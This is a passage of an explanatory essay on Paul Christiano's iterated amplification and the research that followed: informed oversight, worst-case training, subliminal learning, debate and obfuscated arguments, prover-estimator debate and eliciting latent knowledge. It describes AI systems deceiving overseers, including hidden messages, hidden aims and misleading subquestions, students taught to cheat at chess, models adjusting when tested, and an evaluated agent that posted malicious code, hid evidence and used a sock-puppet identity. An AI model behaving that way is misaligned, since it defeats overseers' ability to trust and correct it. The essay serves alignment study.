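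He also saw the approach as circular, because imitating a person this closely would take a very powerful AI, and developers would have to control that AI before they had the method meant to let them do so. Later models would also have to imitate whole groups of earlier imitations without losing the person's good intentions.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed training a million different predictors of human behaviour, comparing them with real people whenever the predictors disagreed, and discarding the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would make everything a million times more expensive. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable, and thought that even a method ten times as expensive was almost certainly doomed. He had considered training many predictors implicitly within one model, but had become pessimistic about that too.

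Christiano was counting on rough imitations instead. They would make many mistakes, but he thought they could still be safe if none of them contained harmful optimisation. He relied on informed oversight and training against worst cases to ensure this. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

### An overseer who knows what the model knows

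Informed oversight means the overseer can work out everything the model knows about how good its answer is. The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* explains why even an overseer smarter than the model can fail at this.

One example is a Sudoku with several solutions. The model fills in some of the squares and should get a reward if they belong to a complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions will differ from the model's, so it can't tell whether the model's squares are right. The model can easily fix this by showing its full solution.

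In the other, harder example, the model produces pictures of cats, which should not contain hidden messages. If the overseer can't detect a well-hidden message, it has to give the same reward to pictures with and without one, so the reward doesn't discourage hidden messages. A model that leaves messages out can't demonstrate this either, because there is no short proof that a picture contains no message. The same is true of hidden bugs in a large program.

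Arbital suggests letting the overseer see how the model reached its answer, but this requires some understanding of how the model thinks. Christiano proposed that the model share its weights with a second model that explains the first one's actions. But training may have taught the model things that no explanation captures, and a model can defend a wrong answer with an argument so long that nobody finds the flaw.

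### Training against the worst case

Even an overseer who correctly judges everything a model does in training can miss a rare failure, because the situation that causes it may never come up. The AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) discusses dividing alignment into scalable oversight and the prevention of catastrophes.

Christiano described three ways to prevent rare failures:

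- Adversarial training uses another system to search for inputs that make the model fail, and then trains the model on them.
- Verification tries to prove mathematically that no input can make the model fail.
- Transparency means looking inside the model to see under what conditions it would behave differently.

Adversarial training can fix only the failures that its search finds. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the tenth would take about 17 minutes and the thirtieth about 34 years. A widely used system will encounter far more situations than any search can try, so it may fail in ways the search missed.

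*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes an early test of adversarial training. A language model continued stories, and a filter had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. People used a tool to help them find injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers trained the filter on those examples. Any reader can recognise such failures, but in iterated amplification the overseer may have trouble recognising a failure as well as finding it.

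Verification requires a precise definition of failure, and nobody can give one for harmful behaviour in general. Christiano suggested using the judgement of a slow but trusted overseer as the definition. A reader objected that proofs normally require checking against the definition a huge number of times, which would be very slow if each check meant consulting the overseer.

To show why transparency matters, Christiano imagines aliens who have bred humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always cooperate in tests. But if the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would try to escape at the first opportunity.

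He worried more about malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence against people, than about ordinary mistakes. He thought malign failures might be easier to find because training only makes a part of the model intelligent if that part does something useful during training. The part that could later plan something harmful must therefore already be active during training, and an overseer might notice it. Even so, he considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning machine-learning systems might be impossible.

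### Why a model might have aims of its own

Training selects for behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. A model that plans ahead may therefore pursue a different aim from the one it was trained for, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two aims match. Good results in training show only that the model behaves acceptably on average in situations like those it was trained on.

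Yudkowsky compares this kind of training to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on more of their genes, but it didn't give them the explicit goal of doing so. They have hundreds of smaller goals instead, and he expects the same of any AI that becomes generally intelligent through such training.

Christiano replied that evolution made no attempt to prevent this. Developers can train a model in situations where the intended goal and other likely goals lead to different actions, or where the model appears to be unobserved. He also compared training a corrigible AI to breeding an animal for docility, which should be easier than breeding it to care about one precise goal. He thought people had a reasonable chance of breeding docile superhumans with methods they already know. His comparison shows that evolution is weak evidence about how hard the problem is, but the aliens would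 also have seen their humans act docile while being observed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up traits from the model it learns from, even if the training data seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

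1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
4. A student model trains on the lists without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes shows the teacher's love of cats.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student model acquired its teacher's preference when both came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones.

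Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that more complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to count letters with 95.2% accuracy, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's.

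They also altered a teacher's internal activity to make it cheat at chess. A student trained on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Students trained on lists from a normal teacher, or from teachers altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Researchers usually train the student with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of a certain size and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it saw the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without one. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

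The students in *Beyond Owls* were also trained with LoRA, so those experiments don't show whether complex traits would pass on if all the weights were trainable. Research on subliminal learning has so far shown that filtering the text isn't always enough to keep out hidden traits, but not that every form of distillation passes them on.

Researchers are also working on defences. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, argue that the teacher's data contains slight preferences that the student can detect, and that each training step moves the student a little further towards the trait. They limited this movement and reduced the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss in performance on the main task. Their method requires knowing which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find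 and block traits that developers haven't identified in advance.

Iterated amplification meets the main condition for subliminal learning, because X learns from answers that copies of X helped to write. A person could read every answer and find nothing wrong. If developers noticed an unwanted trait and started again from the original base model, training on the old answers might bring the trait back. Using a different base model would probably prevent this, but then the developers couldn't simply keep training the same model, as the 2018 algorithm does.

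Subliminal learning also weakens the argument that imitative amplification is safe because HCH consists only of people. In practice, models write most of the answers that X learns from, and those models may pass on more than the content of their answers.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that subliminal learning concerns a single round of distillation, so it is less clear what would happen over many rounds. The students in *Beyond Owls* all showed the trait less strongly than their teachers, so a trait might fade if each round started with a fresh copy of the base model and nothing else in the training encouraged it. If the model instead keeps its weights from round to round, it doesn't have to learn the trait again.

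### One small step at a time

Christiano's argument that iterated amplification can be safe is, like the one for recursive reward modelling, a proof by induction in outline:

1. People train a first model, X₁, that is weak enough for them to align.
2. A person and several copies of X₁ form an overseer that is smarter than X₁ and, if amplification preserves good aims, equally well-meaning.
3. This overseer trains X₂, which is smarter than X₁ but not as smart as the overseer. Informed oversight and worst-case training keep X₂ aligned.
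4. Copies of X₂ then help to oversee X₃, and so on.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people would lose to an untrusted system of unlimited power. But he argues that they never have to face one, because they can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they try to build one with an IQ of 200. He expects the overseer to be only slightly less intelligent than the model in training, even if amplification doesn't work.

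Small steps don't remove the risk by themselves. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all 100 steps in a sequence succeed only 37% of the time. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number, so it lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk of each step by more than half.

The induction also needs a first model that is really aligned. Yudkowsky expects that any system able to predict complicated human judgements will already be powerful enough to contain a mind with aims of its own. In a 2017 discussion, another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would argue that even if X₁ itself isn't very intelligent, the learning process that produces it has to be powerful, and may therefore produce hidden aims from the start. There would then be no aligned model from which to build the first overseer. The participant added that going through a long series of aligned models would probably take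 too long, and that someone else would build the powerful AI directly.

Christiano answered that X₁ would be less capable than a person and similar to the AI of the time, so anyone who thought the first step would fail should be able to name something that such systems couldn't do. Later experiments partly support him, since language models far below superintelligence have split up questions and summarised books from summaries of their parts. But these experiments tested how well the models did the work, and a model with hidden aims might do it equally well.

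The argument also assumes that developers supervise a model while its abilities grow gradually. A participant in a later discussion instead expected developers to make models smarter than people by training them on tasks that can be checked automatically, then add some scalable oversight at the end. The first model they had to oversee would then already be smarter than they are, and they would have no slightly weaker, trusted model to help them.

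## Flaws and knowledge that the overseer cannot find

A slightly weaker, trusted model helps an overseer only if together they can find the flaws in a stronger model's answer. Researchers learned how hard this can be when they tested debate, a method closely related to iterated amplification.

### One path down the tree

In debate, two copies of a model defend different answers to a question in front of a human judge. One debater supports its answer with several subclaims. The other disputes one of them, the first debater supports that subclaim with smaller ones, and so on until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. IDA tries to reproduce the conclusion of a whole tree of questions, whereas debate follows one path from top to bottom. In a tree with ten levels and ten questions per person, a debate would visit 10 of the 1.1 billion positions. This can work because an opponent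 chooses the path, and if a wrong answer depends on a wrong subclaim, the opponent should dispute that subclaim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a standard library, and the remaining disagreement is about which version of the library the company's live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

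### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which both the debaters and the judges were people. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were contractors who had passed a short critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they couldn't simply work out the answers themselves.

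Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the new rules required both sides to state explicit claims and objections. Others used ambiguous words and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when it made a statement. The copy hasn't seen which part of the argument was attacked later. A person can't be copied, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

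The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion, in which a few steps are wrong but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false but unable to point to a mistake, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number x, and claims that there is no factor below x and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably identifying the false one, round after round, would amount to factoring the number.

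The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. In this example, a judge could probably learn to distrust searches through ranges of numbers, but the dishonest physics arguments had no such recognisable feature.

### How to build one

A debater who has to defend an answer can pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. They can defend each of these two statements in the same way.

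In formal logic, suppose that F is false and that A has a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater asserts A, and also that A implies F, written A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these is false. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain claim B, and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, they do the same with a claim C. There are now four assertions, and again exactly one is false:

| Is A true? | Is the extra claim true? | The one false assertion |
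|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Someone who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true can only guess which assertion is false. Every further round doubles the number of assertions, so after 13 rounds there are 8,192, of which one is false.

Checking steps at random does little to solve this problem. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, 100 random checks will find the mistake 1% of the time, and you would need 5,000 checks for an even chance of finding it. But if the conclusion can be false only when at least 1,000 steps are wrong, 100 checks will find a mistake more than 99.99% of the time when it is false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to check, or if it is so robust that only many mistakes could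 overturn it. They think many important decisions don't have arguments of either kind.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that when a person does the checking, each extra check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject the argument. After 100 checks, the reviewer will have rejected about 63% of sound arguments.

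The honest physics arguments were fragile in this way. The argument already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. At the bottom of the tree, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, for example 100% against 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to decide for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of them.

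One reader suggested that the honest debater could debate whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons would be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem makes everything messy and another keeps it clean. That feeling comes from solving many problems and is hard to break down into steps a beginner can check.

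The researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some of the arguments may be easier to refute than they seemed. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that honest debaters might need an impossible amount of computation. The new finding in 2020 was that people could create such situations in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question the team studied.

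### Why this affects iterated amplification

Obfuscated arguments are a problem for IDA too, even though nobody in it is assigned to defend a false answer, as Barnes explained in a reply under the post. Their counterpart in IDA is a way of splitting a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. A tree of subquestions that splits the question badly can lead to a wrong answer, and people can't always tell it from one that splits the question well and leads to a right answer unless they work through the whole tree, which IDA is supposed to make unnecessary.

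This could happen by accident, for example when checking whether a computer network is secure. Suppose the overseer H divides the network into 8,192 parts and asks the model X whether each part has a weakness. Exactly one does, but X has no idea which. "No" is by far the most likely answer for every part, so X gives it each time and is right 8,191 times. H wrongly concludes that the network is secure, and X then trains on that conclusion.

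More accurate copies wouldn't fix this, because each answer is already over 99.9% likely to be right. Voting among the copies wouldn't fix it either, because they all lack the same knowledge. X may even have had good reason to think the network was insecure, such as its resemblance to networks that attackers had broken into, but H never asked about that.

It could also happen on purpose. As training goes on, H may come to rely on X to suggest subquestions. A model with aims of its own could then propose subquestions that lead to a conclusion that serves those aims, even if all the copies that answer them are honest.

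### What limited debaters can establish

The problem greatly weakens debate's theoretical guarantees. The original proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computation, who would always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to extend this result to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long, provided each step is easy to check. They knew that no real debater has unlimited computation, but hoped that a model's learned concepts would let it work through such huge arguments anyway.

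They came to think this was too optimistic. If debaters can use only a polynomial amount of computation, Barnes and Christiano expect that people can trust only answers to problems in the complexity class MA. These are problems with polynomial-length proofs that a randomized checker can verify with high probability, so the debaters have to be able to produce the entire argument. A reader proposed having both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and quote each other's weak passages. Barnes replied that this works but reaches only MA.

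Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later designed doubly-efficient debate around this limit. In this method, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, one AI writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, however much the dishonest side uses.

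A model may reach a conclusion through shortcuts learned from an enormous amount of text. Writing out an argument for the same conclusion in steps that a person can judge could take far longer than the model has time for. Expanding only the disputed steps would shorten the argument, but then the first debater can again give answers that neither side knows how to check.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the second debater test the first with questions of the same kind whose answers the second already knows. If the first debater makes claims about where RSA-2048 has no factors, the second could multiply two large primes and ask the first to factor the product. If the first can't, the judge has no reason to trust its claims about RSA-2048. This works only in some cases, because not every kind of question allows someone to plant an answer.

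### Estimating where the mistake might be

The reply by Brown-Cohen and colleagues changes what the second debater has to do. In prover-estimator debate, that debater, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to give reasonable probabilities:

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator says how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
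3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover gains or loses points depending on whether it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error. The estimator's score is the exact opposite.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, the person judges the remaining claim directly.

Let p be the estimator's first estimate for a claim, and p′ the probability that its estimates for the subclaims imply for the same claim. The prover's average reward for that round is proportional to

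a(p′ − p)

where a is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". In the last round, the person's verdict takes the place of p′, counting as 1 for true and 0 for false.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. In the older form of debate, the opponent has to find the false one and succeeds one time in ten. Here the estimator says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each of them a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten, the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. Otherwise it loses 0.9. The average is

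0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so the obfuscated argument earns the prover nothing.

For an honest prover to earn more than that, the protocol has to assume that the prover's argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Small doubts about the subclaims then cause only small doubts about the conclusion.

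Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10. A dishonest estimator could then deny a true claim by saying that one of the ten subclaims is false. Its estimate for each subclaim would be off by only ten percentage points.

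If the prover can answer all its subclaims and its argument is ρ-stable, it earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d levels, whatever the estimator does. If the prover often lies, an estimator with somewhat more computation can keep the prover's average reward lower. Stability is needed only to reward honest arguments. A dishonest prover gains nothing by making an unstable argument, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

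The reward has to be large enough for training to detect. If claims are split into ten subclaims at each of five levels, following a random path would catch a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs about 1,000 debates (4⁵) to produce a useful signal. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ is 10 and prover-estimator debate needs as many debates as following a random path.

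The proof's bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method of constructing one needs the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find the estimator another way. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, and a judge could still be wrong about any one of them. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors.

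### Barnes's doubts

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the result in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes wrote that the technical work had really impressed her, but she didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. People can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then they also lose the honest arguments that look the same. As far as she could tell, the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post.

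She saw two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may rarely come up, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because there is usually a short, stable argument for whatever a model knows. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second is that researchers might find a protocol for determining whether debaters would notice a flaw if there was one. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly see whether a lemma in the honest proof is right, but they have no similar way to see where the factors are.

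Irving agreed with her assessment. He thought researchers hadn't studied the problem enough because later experiments had been too small to detect it. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges that tested whether the method reaches the right answer very reliably, not whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Most of the experiments on AI critics and human-AI teams measured improvement over a baseline.

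The discussion raised two other assumptions. First, the prover and estimator must be roughly equal, for instance copies of one model. Otherwise, the prover may know where the flaw is and avoid it. Second, the judge's errors must not all be in the same direction. If people always rate pleasant claims as likely, the prover can choose subclaims that exploit this. Irving called such biases a big issue and noted that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, a subject people love to be optimistic about.

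Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support a claim. Whether people can recognise independent evidence is an open question. Another idea is to use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument, and debate for claims that depend on many uncertain observations. This wouldn't directly fix IDA, where nobody is rewarded for estimating how likely each subanswer is to be wrong.

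### Knowledge that comes without an argument

All of this concerns knowledge that someone could, in principle, explain step by step. Barnes and Christiano distinguish it from knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may have good reason to be 90% sure of a diagnosis but be unable to write down an argument that would make a layperson equally sure.

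Machine translation is a clearer case. A model might learn to translate between two languages from large amounts of text in each, without seeing any translated sentences. The evidence for its interpretation of a sentence would then be that the interpretation fits millions of other sentences, and no short argument can convey this. Barnes mentions this example, which comes from Christiano, as a counterexample to the hope that models can always give compact arguments for what they have learned.

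Christiano had described what an overseer would need in 2019, under the name ascription universality. An overseer is universal in this sense if it knows everything that the model it oversees knows. A model has no list of beliefs to compare, so people have to ascribe beliefs to its computation, and the condition should hold for every reasonable way of doing so. If o is the overseer's estimate of some quantity X and m is the estimate ascribed to the model, then the expected value of X should be

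E(X | o, m) = o

Stated precisely, informed oversight requires that once someone has heard the overseer's estimate, learning the model's estimate gives them no reason to change their mind. If the model recommends a transit plan because it expects a certain bridge to close, the overseer must be able to find that out. Christiano hoped that a person with enough copies of a model could meet this standard, but obfuscated arguments suggest that the person may fall short even on knowledge that an argument supports.

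### Learning the prior

In 2020, Christiano proposed another approach for knowledge that comes from data, called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation in Barnes's terminology. It starts from the fact that a model and a person can draw different lessons from the same examples. Suppose a set of labelled photographs shows huskies only in snow. A neural network may learn that any dog in snow is a husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. A person would find it more plausible that huskies are large dogs that look like wolves.

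The idea is to search for a set of notes z that would help a person to make predictions, instead of training a model to predict directly. For labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), training looks for the notes that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where P stands for the person's own judgement. The first term is higher if the person finds the notes plausible, and the second is higher if the notes lead the person to the correct labels. The person then uses the notes to label new photographs, and a model learns to imitate those labels. How the system treats unfamiliar cases therefore depends on what people find plausible, not on the habits of a neural network.

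The notes for dogs might fill a page, but those for medicine or economics would be too long for anyone to read in full. Another model would have to store them and answer questions about them, and people would need amplification or debate to judge whether its answers were plausible. So learning the prior might help with knowledge from data, but it still relies on people finding the flaws in notes too long for them to read.

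### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report for the Alignment Research Center on a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Their main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's doors and other machinery, and people watch through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the camera will show after any sequence of actions.

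Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor can forecast the image correctly only if it somehow tracks what happened, so its internal state should contain the information that the diamond is gone. People looking at the screen still see a diamond, so they would like to train a second part, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

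They can train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in these cases. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises, a direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. For the vault, they would answer as follows:

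| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera works | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| The diamond is gone and the camera works | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| The diamond is gone and a picture hides this | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

They differ only in the last row, and people can't label such cases correctly. If people include some by mistake, they will label them "It's there", which rewards the human simulator. So more labels of the same kind don't help.

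The report considers using AI assistants to help people understand the vault better, as iterated amplification would. That would move many cases from the last row into the rows above it. But training may teach a model things faster than people and their assistants can make sense of them, and some cases would then always remain in the last row. The report looks for a method that works even in the worst case, and it gives a possible counterexample to each proposal it examines.

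### What researchers have found inside models

Experiments since then make one part of the story more credible, because they show that models often have knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews several such findings. In one, researchers read a model's internal activity with a linear probe, a very simple classifier, and recovered correct answers even when the model's outputs were wrong. The paper's own method trains a second personality inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states, to report what the model knows.

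*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that locates the parts of a model that seem to hold the relevant knowledge, and tests whether changing them changes the model's behaviour. This is meant to separate real knowledge from coincidental patterns. The method identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. For example, one model answered as if it knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. An auditor then tried to discover the secret with various techniques. In every setting, the best techniques had the auditor write the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. The continuation revealed the secret, so the auditor didn't have to look inside the model.

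*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead changes the training signal. It trains a model with evaluators of differing quality and tells the model how good each one is. Users later ask the model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator in its training. The model might do this, or it might learn what an even more attentive person would believe.

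These studies can measure success because the researchers know the right answers or planted the secret themselves. Their tests are like the cases in the vault example where the camera works. A high success rate is useful evidence that the knowledge exists and that simple methods can extract some of it. It is weaker evidence about knowledge that no person has, because a method that only finds what people would say could score just as well in these studies.

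### From amplification to the grading problem

In 2017, Christiano's approach depended on informed oversight, and he expected amplification to provide most of it. By 2020, he and Barnes had given up hope that debate or IDA could verify every piece of knowledge with an argument, however long, that people can follow step by step. They described their aim as learning anything that a model knows, and were looking at learning the prior for knowledge that debate couldn't verify. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which made eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) its first subject.

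The aim stayed the same throughout. In an appendix to the 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano explain that a model that recommends a plan because of the consequences it expects should also tell people what those consequences are. When the correct answers aren't known, almost any reward favours answers that sound plausible to a supervisor over answers the model has better reason to give. IDA was meant to solve this by making the supervisor better informed. ELK addresses the case where the supervisor still knows less than the model.

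In his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. It had long seemed possible in theory that this training would lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and he thought recent incidents showed that this was more than theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

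He gave higher figures in November. According to Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, he said that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if development didn't slow. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said in lectures in Toronto the same month that the risk over three years was high and, if development continues as fast as possible, "something like a coin flip". The coin-flip figure isn't directly comparable with the 15%, which allowed for the chance that developers or governments slow down. In September, he had also described his numbers as a rough way of expressing beliefs, not the output of a model.

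Part of Christiano's warning in Toronto was that training teaches models to game their grading. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, described learning from human ratings as a temporary fix because it rewards high scores rather than actual help. Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second identity, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

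The maintainer was in much the same position as the people watching the vault, because the agent controlled part of what they saw. In another of the lectures, Christiano said that models can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A human simulator would do the same. These incidents don't prove that models contain a human simulator, since a model can learn to please graders in many ways, but they show that the incentive described in 2020 affects real systems.

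For now, Christiano advises developers to slow down and not train larger models until they have better safeguards. For superintelligence, he hopes that AI systems will work out how to align their successors while AI research is speeding up. People would then have to decide whether to trust an AI system's solution, which may rest on a very long argument or on knowledge that they don't have.
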